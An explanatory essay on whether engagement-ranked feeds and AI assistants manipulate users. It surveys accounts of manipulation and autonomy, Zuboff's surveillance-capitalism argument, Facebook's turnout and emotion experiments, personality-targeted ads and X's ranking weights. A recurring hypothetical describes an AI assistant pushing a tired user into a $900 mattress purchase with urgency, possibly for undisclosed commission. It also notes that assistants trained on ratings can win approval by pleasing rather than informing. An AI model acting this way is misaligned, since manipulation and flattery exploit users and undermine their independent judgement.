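# Behavioural manipulation by prediction-based platforms, and whether AI assistants threaten autonomy in the same way

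## What manipulation and autonomy mean

Many online platforms, such as social networks and video sites, select and order what each user sees by predicting their behaviour and favouring material likely to keep them active, because activity brings in advertising revenue. Since the late 2010s, philosophers, lawyers and regulators have argued over whether this amounts to manipulation and whether it weakens people's autonomy, their capacity to form and act on beliefs, desires and decisions that are their own. The argument now extends to AI assistants, general-purpose systems that answer, advise or act for a user through conversation.

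Suppose Ruth plans to be asleep by eleven. At half past ten she opens a video app that starts each clip as the last one ends. She puts the phone down at ten past midnight, annoyed with herself. Nobody at the company chose those clips for her or knew that she wanted to sleep.

The same Ruth now asks an AI assistant why she keeps waking up tired. It gives a sympathetic reply that, again, nobody at the company wrote. It brings up the sore back she mentioned last week, blames her old mattress, recommends a particular model and adds that the discount ends tonight. She buys the mattress for $900, though she had not thought of buying one when the conversation began.

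A ranked feed uses a model trained on records of past behaviour to estimate how likely a user is to click on, reply to or keep watching each available item. Software turns these estimates into a score for each item and shows the highest-scoring items first. Measured activity of this kind is usually called engagement. An assistant uses a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, to compose a reply piece by piece from the conversation so far. After this training, developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its replies, often through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward.

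### Kinds of influence

A friend who shows Ruth good evidence that using screens late at night spoils her sleep is persuading her, because Ruth can examine the reasons and reject them. A landlord who threatens to evict her unless she signs a new contract is coercing her, because the threat leaves her only one sensible option. Deception gives someone a false belief. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of someone who gets a partner to clean the house by lying that a parent is about to visit. A nudge changes the setting of a choice but leaves the options open, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. Manipulation, in a broad sense that most writers could accept as a start, works by bypassing or exploiting a person's decision-making instead of engaging it. A stock example is Iago, who drops a handkerchief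 where it will feed Othello's jealousy.

It is not always clear what counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a form of it, and they think arranging a cafeteria shelf to influence people's choices is plausibly manipulative too, though perhaps justified. Defenders of nudges reply that something has to go at eye level. A platform could similarly argue that the posts in a feed have to come in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers the shelf argument with the example of a crowded subway train. Some jostling is inevitable there, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview. In the same way, the need for some order does not excuse whichever order a company picks.

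### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately steers a person's decision by exploiting a weak spot in how they decide, in a way they do not notice and could not easily discover. Secrecy matters because people can take account of an influence they know about. Susser and colleagues argue that digital technology suits this kind of influence unusually well because constant tracking exposes individual weak spots, interfaces adapt to each user, and people stop noticing familiar devices.

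Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what exactly the account requires to be hidden, and whether Ruth's feed fits depends on the answer. She knows that the app is there to hold her attention, but not that, say, its ranking model has detected that she watches for longer after bad days at work. The feed therefore fits if the mechanism has to be hidden, but not if the aim does. The assistant is easier to classify. If the mattress seller paid an undisclosed commission, the exchange would meet the definition, at least if the pitch exploited her tiredness. The exchange would no longer meet it if the commission were clearly labelled, even if Ruth still bought the mattress.

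That last result is hard to accept. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes a marketing expert who knows exactly why advertisements for baby products follow her around as she nears thirty, yet begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Guilt trips and nagging also work when the target can see them. The result raises a problem about responsibility too. If an influence stops being manipulation once its target notices it, then whether anyone manipulated Ruth depends on how alert she was, and the natural policy is to train users instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues regard an open guilt trip as an attempt at manipulation that failed to stay hidden, but it is harder to call the baby advertisements a failed attempt, since they did make the woman doubt her plan.

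Their definition also includes intent, so if no human means to keep Ruth awake, the feed itself cannot be the manipulator. A critic then has to look for intent among the people who chose what the system should maximise, and sometimes it is there. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, recalls that Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, spoke of a product that would "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk notes that even in this case, the link between a general intention and its effect on one user is tenuous.

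A second account, from political philosophy, drops the requirement of secrecy. It counts undermining another person's decision-making power in order to change their behaviour as manipulation, for instance by preying on emotions, passing whims or mental shortcuts. Decision-making power is roughly the ability to pick the option that advances one's goals, given what one believes. Casinos weaken it by concealment when they leave clocks off the walls, but many human weaknesses affect people just as much when they know about them. Autoplay may exploit one of these, since Ruth can see it and could switch it off, yet is still watching at midnight. But a good novel could also have kept her up, and it is not obvious when a product has undermined her decision and when it has simply offered something she prefers to sleep.

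Whether an assistant that earns commission manipulates someone by recommending a product depends on the details. Urging a tired person late at night to buy immediately plausibly weakens her judgement, even if the assistant discloses the commission, whereas giving her the same recommendation with the evidence, the return policy and a suggestion to sleep on it plausibly does not. An appeal to emotion is not enough to make a recommendation manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic images of the effects of smoking appeal to emotion but are not obviously manipulative.

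This second account gives only a sufficient condition, so an influence that fails the test may still be manipulative on other grounds. It also treats the wrong as more serious when the influence is more likely to succeed and when the person ends up with a much worse option. Its proponents think that most individual effects are small and that the larger problem is the power platforms hold over whole populations. When nobody intends the particular effect, whether the condition is met depends on how the phrase "in order to" is read. A company that sets a system to raise viewing time has a very general purpose, which may be enough. The condition does not settle whether software alone could have such a purpose.

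Klenk's own proposal turns on why the influencer chose the method. In Klenk's formal version, M acts manipulatively towards S when two things are true:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method.
- M disregards whether that method shows S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this carelessness, but later changed the term to indifference because manipulators are often careful about everything else. In one of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks doing so will win her the election. Klenk still considers her manipulative.

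The formal version presupposes someone with aims. Elsewhere Klenk lets a system's function stand in for human intention, which is the proposal's biggest difference from its rivals. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, and showing them reasons to watch plays no part in what it selects. On this account, Ruth's feed is manipulative even though nobody planned her evening. Klenk (2020) had already drawn the same conclusion about newsfeed algorithms in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*. Another of Klenk's examples is automated testing of web pages, in which software shows different designs to different visitors and installs whichever sells more. A shop owner can end up with a deceptive page that no human set out to make.

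An assistant can manipulate someone even when what it says is true and relevant. If its training favoured replies that close sales, the exchange was manipulative even if the mattress really is to blame. Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced had the aim been to show this person her reasons. A gap between the two is a sign of indifference. His claim in early 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output to any goal except predicting text was too simple, because developers were already training assistants on human ratings, and a reply can earn a good rating by pleasing as well as by informing.

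The drawback of this account is its breadth. Klenk concedes that it may make all generative AI manipulative, and it also applies to parents who use whatever works to get a small child into bed. He treats "manipulative" as a neutral description, so whether a given case is wrong is a separate question. The definition also describes only the manipulator's side, so showing that Ruth was manipulated, and not just exposed to a manipulative system, takes evidence about Ruth.

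Those who find this too permissive can handle unintended effects in several other ways listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: they can deny that machines manipulate at all, say that machines do so only in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care to rule out manipulative methods. The last option has the advantage of holding a human responsible without claiming that anyone meant to disrupt Ruth's sleep.

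### Autonomy and independent judgement

Autonomy is self-government over one's desires and choices. Susser and colleagues follow other philosophers in dividing it into two conditions, competency and authenticity. Competency is the ability to think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. Authenticity means that one would, on reflection, endorse the desires and values behind the choice as one's own, though one need not reflect every time. Ruth's competency is in doubt at midnight because she is failing to act on her intention. Her authenticity is in doubt with the mattress because the desire began in the middle of a conversation, and she may or may not stand by it next week.

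Independent judgement is the counterpart for belief, which means weighing reasons oneself and being able to disagree with a source. It matters more obviously for the assistant, which gave Ruth an explanation for her tiredness. If she believes it only because the reply was fluent and kind, she has lost some independence of judgement, even if she never buys anything. She need not work everything out alone. People take a doctor's word all the time, and Klenk points out that accepting testimony from a credible source skips deliberation without being manipulation. But she does need to be able to ask for grounds, check them elsewhere and say no.

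A user's beliefs and choices can be undermined separately. In *Situating Vulnerability*, a proposal for governing humanlike chatbots, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) distinguish situations in which agreeable replies distort what a user believes from those in which the user's decisions shift to the system. They add that each reply can be warm and apt even when the whole sequence harms the user's beliefs, attachments and capacity to act. Inspecting only the message about the mattress could therefore miss the problem.

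Even if Ruth sleeps well on the new mattress and has no complaints, her satisfaction does not prove that she chose it autonomously. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms a person even when it is for her own good, because it interferes with how she decides. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, who would be glad to lose it but deeply suspicious about the cause. Ruth's consent does not prove autonomy either, because she accepted the terms of both services with no way of knowing which of her weaknesses would influence her choice. A system might even change the standard by which she consents. Klenk imagines a generative AI that leads its users to believe that covert influence is legitimate, and their approval would hardly show that it is.

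The same caution applies to evidence about what people want. Revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Ruth's behaviour suggests that she wanted a hundred minutes of video, but at breakfast she would say that she wanted to sleep. Either can be misleading, because behaviour can reflect an impulse or a lack of alternatives, and a stated wish can describe the person Ruth would like to be. A company that optimises for only one kind of preference is choosing which of her conflicting wants to serve.

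People can also be influenced and still be autonomous. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) gives the example of a passenger who warns the driver of an obstacle, which is welcome influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that even manipulation does not take away autonomy, because it normally leaves the choice with its target, and that much of it, as in courtship, is benign. One reply is that people with false beliefs still choose but are less able to reach the ends they have chosen. This fits the mattress case if the diagnosis was wrong, but it fits the feed less well, since Ruth believed nothing false at midnight. Klenk and Hancock (2019) raise a more practical objection to Susser and colleagues, which is that the claim that manipulative technology reduces autonomy is empirical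 and needs testing.

### Questions for each mechanism

A reader can examine a particular feed or assistant without first settling on a definition. Five questions cover the facts on which the accounts disagree.

1. Whose goal does it serve? A recommendation can serve the user, the company and an advertiser at once, so the telling cases are those in which their goals conflict.
2. Can the user see it? Knowing that a system exerts influence is different from knowing how, or who is paying.
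3. Does it work through reasons? A true statement may still be there only because it sells.
4. Can the user leave or object? Ruth can argue with an assistant as she cannot with a feed, although that helps only if her objection can change the advice.
5. How large is the effect? The answer needs a comparison, such as the same feed in date order or the same question put to a search engine, and it may be tiny for most people and serious for a few.

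## The argument that platforms predict behaviour in order to control it

Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, makes the best-known case that platforms threaten autonomy. She argues that companies such as Google and Facebook make money by predicting what people will do, and that competition has pushed them to go beyond predicting behaviour and shape it. On this view, keeping Ruth up past midnight is close to the purpose of the business. Zuboff calls this system surveillance capitalism. In Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, an interview about her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she says that "the goal now is to automate us".

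### Zuboff's argument in steps

The argument has six steps, some of them much better documented than others.

1. Online services record what their users do and use some of the records to improve the service. Zuboff calls the rest behavioural surplus. Her founding case is Google, which at first used its search logs only to improve search. After the dot-com crash, under pressure from investors, it began using them to match advertisements to users as well, and its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. This much is documented.
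2. Companies use machine learning to turn the surplus into prediction products, which are estimates of what a person will do now, soon or later. This is documented too, most clearly for clicks on advertisements.
3. They sell these predictions in what Zuboff calls behavioural futures markets. Advertising auctions do depend on predictions, but the name is her interpretation. An advertiser buys the chance to show someone a message, and nobody promises to deliver the behaviour.
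4. Competition for better predictions pushes companies to collect more data, and then more varied data, from homes, cars and bodies as well as screens. The spread of connected devices is a matter of record. That the market in predictions drives it is partly an inference.
5. Companies discover that the surest way to predict behaviour is to intervene in it. Zuboff calls the resulting gains economies of action and describes the methods as tuning, herding and conditioning. Particular interventions are documented, while their motive and their overall reach are inferred.
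6. The outcome is a new form of power, which Zuboff calls instrumentarian. Those who hold it can know and shape other people's behaviour for their own ends, without violence and mostly without anyone noticing. This is an inference from economies of action and can be no stronger than the evidence for them.

That evidence consists of cases. Players of the phone game Pokémon Go went where the game led them, and restaurants and shops paid to be among the destinations. Zuboff also quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said that his company's methods could make people, even if only 5% of them, do things they otherwise would not have done. Other cases are closer to illustrations. In the interview, she describes an offer of running shoes that arrives while the endorphins from a Sunday run are still high, but she names no company that does this. The cases show that companies intervene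 in behaviour and charge for it, but not how often the interventions work or whether companies intervene in order to improve their predictions.

### What an advertising auction sells

When Ruth opens an app, the platform has a space to fill and many advertisers competing for it. In the simplest kind of auction, each advertiser bids an amount per click. Software multiplies the bid by the predicted probability that Ruth will click, and the highest product wins:

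expected revenue from one view = bid per click × predicted probability of a click

Suppose a mattress company bids $2 per click and the model predicts a 0.1% chance that Ruth will click on its advertisement. A tea company bids only $0.75 per click, but the predicted chance that she will click on its advertisement is 0.4%. The mattress advertisement is worth $2 per thousand views to the platform and the tea advertisement $3, so Ruth sees the tea. Real auctions also consider other factors, such as the quality of the advertisement. Accurate predictions are worth so much because a platform that overestimates Ruth's interest in tea can give the space to the wrong bidder.

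Small changes in these probabilities matter a great deal to advertisers. Say the mattress company pays $5 for a thousand views and earns $10 from the average click. At a click rate of 0.1%, it gets one click and earns $10. A better message that raises the rate to 0.2% brings in two clicks and $20. The company's revenue has doubled, but the new message changed what only one viewer in a thousand did. A company selling a tool that produces this improvement can truthfully say it doubles results, and a reader can easily mistake that for power over people's minds.

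The company could have achieved the doubling without persuasion, by showing the old message to a different thousand people, more of whom were already shopping for a mattress. Much of what the industry calls targeting finds people who are likely to respond and doesn't change what they want. This may be intrusive, but it threatens autonomy less than changing their wishes would.

The same arithmetic counts against the idea that companies intervene in order to make behaviour predictable. If an intervention raises an ad's click rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the advertiser's return doubles, but behaviour becomes slightly less predictable, because a prediction that a given viewer will not click is right 998 times in a thousand instead of 999. Advertisers pay for more clicks and sales, and a perfectly predictable population of non-buyers would be worth nothing to them. Zuboff's reasoning fits better where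 the desired behaviour is already likely, as in her example of a company that shuts down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late, but shutting down the engine is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Economies of action would be more defensible as the claim that companies intervene because it is profitable, and that prediction helps them choose whom to influence and how.

### Two experiments on Facebook

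Two studies that Facebook ran with university researchers are the most frequently cited evidence that a platform can change behaviour on a large scale. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, tested a message about voting on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. They randomly divided the adult American users who visited the site that day into three groups:

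- About 60 million people saw an encouragement to vote at the top of their feeds, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had done so.
- 611,044 people saw the same message without the faces.
- 613,096 people saw no message.

The researchers then matched about 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the faces than among those who saw no message, or about four more voters per thousand. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between almost nothing and about 0.7 points. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

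Bond and colleagues also estimated that each close friend who received the message with faces raised a user's own chance of voting by 0.224 points. They put the total increase at 340,000 votes, or 0.14% of the voting-age population, with about 60,000 of those votes direct and 280,000 through friends. The indirect estimate is uncertain, because when the researchers randomly reshuffled the treatment in simulations, chance alone produced effects of up to 0.174 points per friend, not far below the observed 0.224.

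Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the test at the 2012 presidential election, when most people who could be persuaded to vote were already hearing from the campaigns. The simple difference in turnout was 0.17 percentage points, which could have been chance. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, they estimated a difference of 0.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They multiplied 0.0024 by the 14.5 million treated users they could match to voting records, then divided by 0.40 because their records covered about 40% of registered voters. This gave roughly 90,000 direct votes, to which they added 180,000 through friends.

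These results show that a platform can change what people do offline. They are weaker evidence for conditioning, because the message openly asked people to vote and Facebook chose its recipients at random, not by predicting their weak spots. The faces did add social pressure, but so does a neighbour wearing a voting sticker.

The second experiment is closer to what Zuboff describes, because its subjects did not know about it. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered the feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. Software withheld some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. Each affected post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user viewed the feed. Control groups lost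 a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

People who saw fewer positive posts used 0.1 percentage points fewer positive words, or one word in every thousand, and 0.04 points more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.07 points fewer negative words and 0.06 points more positive ones. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 in Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread among individuals. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Users also wrote about 3% less when they saw fewer positive posts, a larger change than the one in tone.

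Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions had spread from one user to another, but they counted words in posts and did not ask users how they felt. Someone whose friends seem less cheerful that week may tone down a cheerful post without feeling any different. The ethical complaint is better supported. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. He also noted that, as a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the rules for federally regulated research.

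### Why tiny effects can matter

An influence's total effect is its average effect per user multiplied by the number of users, so an effect too small for any one user to notice can be large in total. In a close election, a small shift in votes can change the result. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Kramer and colleagues make a similar argument about their weakest result, which they calculated would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's size in early 2013.

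Votes are a better example than words, but even a large number of extra votes does not necessarily change an election's outcome. A banner that everyone sees brings out supporters of both parties. To swing an election, a platform would have to show the banner mainly to one side's likely voters. Platforms have the data to do this, and outsiders might struggle to detect it, but neither turnout experiment tested this kind of targeting.

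An average can also hide differences between people. A 0.1-point change in wording might mean that everyone wrote slightly differently, or that a few people reacted strongly and the rest not at all. The second would be more worrying for autonomy, but the published averages are consistent with both. Experiments that show a message on one day or alter a feed for one week are also too short to establish whether effects build up over years or fade as users get used to them.

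Influencing how a group behaves overall is different from controlling any one person in it. If a message adds four voters per thousand, its sender has some influence over the election but almost none over any particular voter. Zuboff's language of automation and conditioning suggests control over individuals, which the experiments do not support.

### Advertisements matched to personality

If platforms can find individual weak spots, as Susser and colleagues fear, then a message fitted to someone's personality should work better than one that is not. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested this with real advertisements on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database of millions of users' likes and their answers to a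 personality questionnaire. Liking "Stargate", for instance, went with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

Their largest experiment advertised a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women, with some advertisements designed for extraverts and others for introverts. Women who saw the version that matched their presumed personality were no more likely to click, but they were 1.54 times as likely to buy. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought after a matching advertisement, compared with about 10 after a mismatched one. The whole campaign led to 390 purchases, but the retailer made about £4.10 in profit per pound spent on matching advertisements, compared with between £2.20 and £3.00 on the others.

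A second experiment promoted a crossword app to people with high or low openness to experience, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Matching the advert to people's openness raised installations by 31%, but almost all of the gain came from people low in openness. In a third experiment, Matz and colleagues took a game whose existing audience was unusually introverted and replaced the standard call to action with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Installations rose by about 15%. The new message might have worked equally well on anyone, though the researchers report additional evidence that its general appeal did not fully explain the increase.

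Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design could not isolate the effect of matching. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same group of introverted women can therefore reach different women within it. If the software showed the matching version to women who were already more likely to buy, that version would sell more even if its wording had no effect.

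In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, the original researchers accepted that delivery software can threaten the validity of such studies but thought it very unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because each version sold better to the audience it was designed for, which rules out one advertisement simply being better than the other. Still, the software may be better at finding likely buyers when the message and the audience fit. Matching would then be profitable for the advertiser, but the sales would not show that appealing to people's personalities had persuaded them to buy.

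Later work has strengthened the objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) summarises a study that combined simulations with a real test and found that platforms' comparisons of two advertisements mix up the effect of the content with differences in who saw it. It advises marketers to keep using these comparisons to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform, but not to treat them as randomised experiments. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026), the researchers' checks suggested that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had not distributed their advertisements at random.

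Researchers can avoid this difficulty by deciding themselves who sees what. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) describes experiments that compared political advertisements that matched participants' openness to experience with ones that did not. Warning participants that they were being targeted did not remove the advantage of the matched versions. This counts against the idea that manipulation fails once its target notices it, although judging an advertisement persuasive in a study is not the same as changing one's vote. Several of the earlier studies reviewed in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) also support personality matching, but one of the outcomes they measured was the intention to engage rather than engagement itself.

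### What newer evidence adds

Platforms can now automate some of the writing of advertisements as well as their delivery. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to write advertising text, with rewards based on how past advertisements had performed. Meta tested it with 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. Click rates were 6.7% higher than with an earlier model that had learned by imitating selected examples. This comes closer to economies of action than most of Zuboff's cases do, because the software learned from people's behaviour which wording would get more clicks. But if the click rate were 1%, a 6.7% increase would add fewer than seven clicks per 10,000 views. The model also suggested wording to advertisers rather than writing a separate appeal for each viewer.

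The best recent evidence on political advertising comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. For the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, they removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly selected users in a sample of 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation, views of the candidates, campaign contributions or belief in the legitimacy of the election, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately.

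A null result doesn't rule out effects too small to detect. A brief on the study for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, estimates that each additional $1,000 of spending gained at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched sides. At most 8.7 of those votes would come from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 votes per $1,000 for television. The spending might also have raised up to $2,208 in contributions. Buying the advertisements could therefore have made sense for campaigns even if almost nobody changed their mind, just as it made sense for the mattress company to pay for one extra click.

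The study is weaker evidence of what targeting could do in other circumstances. Most of the presidential advertisements went to a party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so few of them were serious attempts to convert anyone. Most voters have also already heard a great deal about a presidential race, so a local referendum might be easier to influence. Even so, removing targeted advertising for six weeks made no visible difference, and anyone who believes it decided recent elections has to explain why.

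### Monopoly, sales talk and ordinary capitalism

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, shares Zuboff's alarm about the power of large technology companies but thinks she is mistaken about where that power comes from. In Pluralistic's *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), he says he does not believe these companies built "a mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners". If a search engine with no serious rivals gives wrong answers, people will believe those answers because they have nowhere else to look. Companies with locked-in customers can decide who repairs a device and which apps it runs. An industry of four or five firms can also agree on the policies it wants and pay to get them.

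Doctorow also argues that stories about irresistible persuasion repeat the industry's sales talk. Companies that sell advertising want customers to believe that it works, and the drugstore executive in Zuboff's account was describing his own firm's product. Advertisers' continued heavy spending suggests that they get something useful, but they might be paying mainly for access to the places where people spend their time, and they would need that access even if platforms stopped using personal data. The experiments on turnout and advertising are better evidence than the spending, and they suggest real effects far smaller than the sales talk implies.

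The disagreement matters for policy because Doctorow wants to break up monopolies, and Zuboff thinks that would not be enough. Her theory supports this doubt, since it holds that competition drives companies to collect more data and intervene more. Five rival video apps might try harder than one to keep Ruth awake. Doctorow's remedy works better if people can easily switch to a service that treats them well, so it depends on whether they would notice the difference and choose that service.

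Other critics think Zuboff misreads capitalism. In a 2019 review of her book, the writer Evgeny Morozov argued that ordinary competition for profit and market position could explain much of what she attributes to a special drive for behavioural data. If so, a firm might collect data while that is profitable and switch to subscriptions or cloud computing when they are more profitable, without losing power. Historians add that businesses watched and rated people long before the internet. In the nineteenth century, American credit agencies collected reports on merchants' habits and character and sold them to lenders.

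Zuboff can accept most of this history. She compares Google's role in surveillance capitalism to that of General Motors in managerial capitalism, and she acknowledges that advertisers have always tried to influence their customers. For her, the new element is the continuous, automated combination of monitoring and intervention, which does exist in ranked feeds and advertising systems. Her description of surveillance capitalism as a "rogue capitalism" is harder to defend, because it suggests that removing one business model would restore a healthier capitalism, and the critics give good reasons to doubt that.

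### Power over the means of prediction

The two political philosophers who define manipulation as undermining someone's decision-making power also raise a different objection to platforms, which holds even if the platforms' influence over each person is slight. Little is usually at stake for someone who buys one product instead of another, so their stronger charge concerns what they call stochastic manipulation, an influence that is unlikely to change any given person but still moves a group by a useful amount.

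They argue that even the people who give in to such an influence have a fairly mild complaint about how they were treated. Suppose a manipulative advertisement reaches a thousand people and sways one. The advertiser exposed them all to the same small risk, and the other 999 can hardly claim a grave wrong. The person who was swayed lost more, but the advertiser showed her no greater disrespect than it showed the rest. This seems right for tea and mattresses. It is less convincing when the person who is swayed suffers badly, however low the average success rate. Matz and colleagues warn, for example, that someone could aim casino advertisements at people with traits linked to problem gambling.

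The structural argument concerns the distribution of power that these encounters create. One person's data is nearly worthless because it reveals little alone and other people's data can replace it, but the combined data of millions lets a company predict behaviour, steer attention and train new systems. The two philosophers call this capacity the means of prediction and object that a few companies control it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Apple and Google could largely set the terms on which governments might use phones to trace infections. No electorate had authorised them to make this choice between privacy and public health.

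Individual consent does little to correct this. A model may need data from only about a fifth of users to make reliable predictions about the rest, so Ruth gains little by withholding hers once enough other people have shared theirs. She can refuse to use the service, but for many people that means giving up much of their work and social life. The philosophers conclude that societies should decide collectively how companies may gather and use such data, a conclusion that does not depend on platforms having complete control over their users.

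The structural view does depend on showing that platforms' power is real, and the evidence for this is uneven. The 2020 advertising study weakens the claim that buyers of targeted messages can reliably move an electorate. The turnout experiments are more favourable to the structural view, because Facebook itself reached tens of millions of people in one day with a message that no rival could match. Other parts of the argument don't require any persuasive effect. A company has power if it holds data that public authorities lack, or decides which sellers appear first, whether or not it can change anyone's mind.

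Outsiders also have trouble finding out how much influence a platform has. Facebook employees co-wrote both turnout studies and the emotion study, and researchers could not have altered users' feeds without the company's cooperation. Only the company can readily run the experiments that would confirm or refute suspicions of manipulation, and it can choose which results to publish. Those suspicions can themselves do damage, because people who suspect that a platform has manipulated their opponents have less reason to argue with them.

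## How engagement ranking chooses what users see

Platforms use a calculation, usually called engagement ranking, to choose which posts and videos to show in a feed when nobody has paid to promote them. It works much like the advertising auction, but uses weights set by the company in place of advertisers' bids.

Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, is the best-documented case. In March 2023 it became the first major platform to publish its ranking formula. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that most large platforms use the same kind of design.

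### From millions of posts to one feed

In 2023, Twitter said its users wrote roughly 500 million posts a day. When Ruth opens the app, software reduces these to a few dozen in four steps. The figures below come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the code that X released in August 2026.

1. Software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts Ruth follows. A model finds the others among accounts she does not follow, by matching posts to her past activity.
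2. A second model estimates how likely Ruth is to respond to each candidate in each of about sixty ways, such as liking it, replying to it, copying its link or reporting it.
3. Software multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results.
4. After some adjustments, software sorts the posts by score. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, for example, so that one busy account cannot fill the feed. Fifty posts survive and Ruth gets 35 of them.

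The third step is the core of the system:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Suppose two posts compete for the top of Ruth's feed. One is a photograph of a friend's new allotment, which she has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of answering. The other insults people from her home town. She has a 2% chance of liking it and a 5% chance of replying. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, which gives:

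pleasant post: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185

provoking post: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.685

The insult ranks first, with almost four times the score, although its predicted number of reactions is lower (7 per hundred views, against 11). The score gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one.

The ranking depends heavily on how much weight the company gives a reply, which has changed several times. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by New York University's research centre CSMaP, records that a reply at first counted as much as 27 retweets. Twitter halved this soon after releasing the code. By August 2026 the basic weight was 5.

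| Weights | Like | Reply | Pleasant post | Provoking post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, first 2023 version | 0.5 | 27 | 0.32 | 1.36 |
| Twitter, revised 2023 version | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.685 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The provoking post scores higher every time, but by a shrinking margin, and X's other rules can now reverse the order. If Ruth and her friend follow each other, X can raise the reply weight for the friend's photograph from 5 to 20, which raises its score to 0.25. If the insult also came from a stranger, X multiplies its score by 0.75, giving 0.195 and ranking it below the photograph.

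Negative weights also affect the ranking. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a thread on the December 2026 release, the commentator Mick gives the weight for tapping "not interested" as −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. At the August weight, a 0.4% chance that Ruth would tap "not interested" on the insult lowers its score by 0.17, which is enough on its own to put the photograph first. X has also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to these posts do not count. Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in force.

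The formula multiplies the weight for reporting a post, −234, by the probability that this particular viewer will report it. Reports are so rare that the weight has to be large to have any effect. Some users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, but the formula does not count reports already made.

### What platforms have disclosed

X has published far more about its ranking system since 2023. In May 2026, it described a ranking model based on Grok, its language model. Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) that X added the working weights and the code that filters posts on 13 August. Much less is public about other platforms. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a December 2021 report that TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch a video and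 whether they would like it or comment on it.

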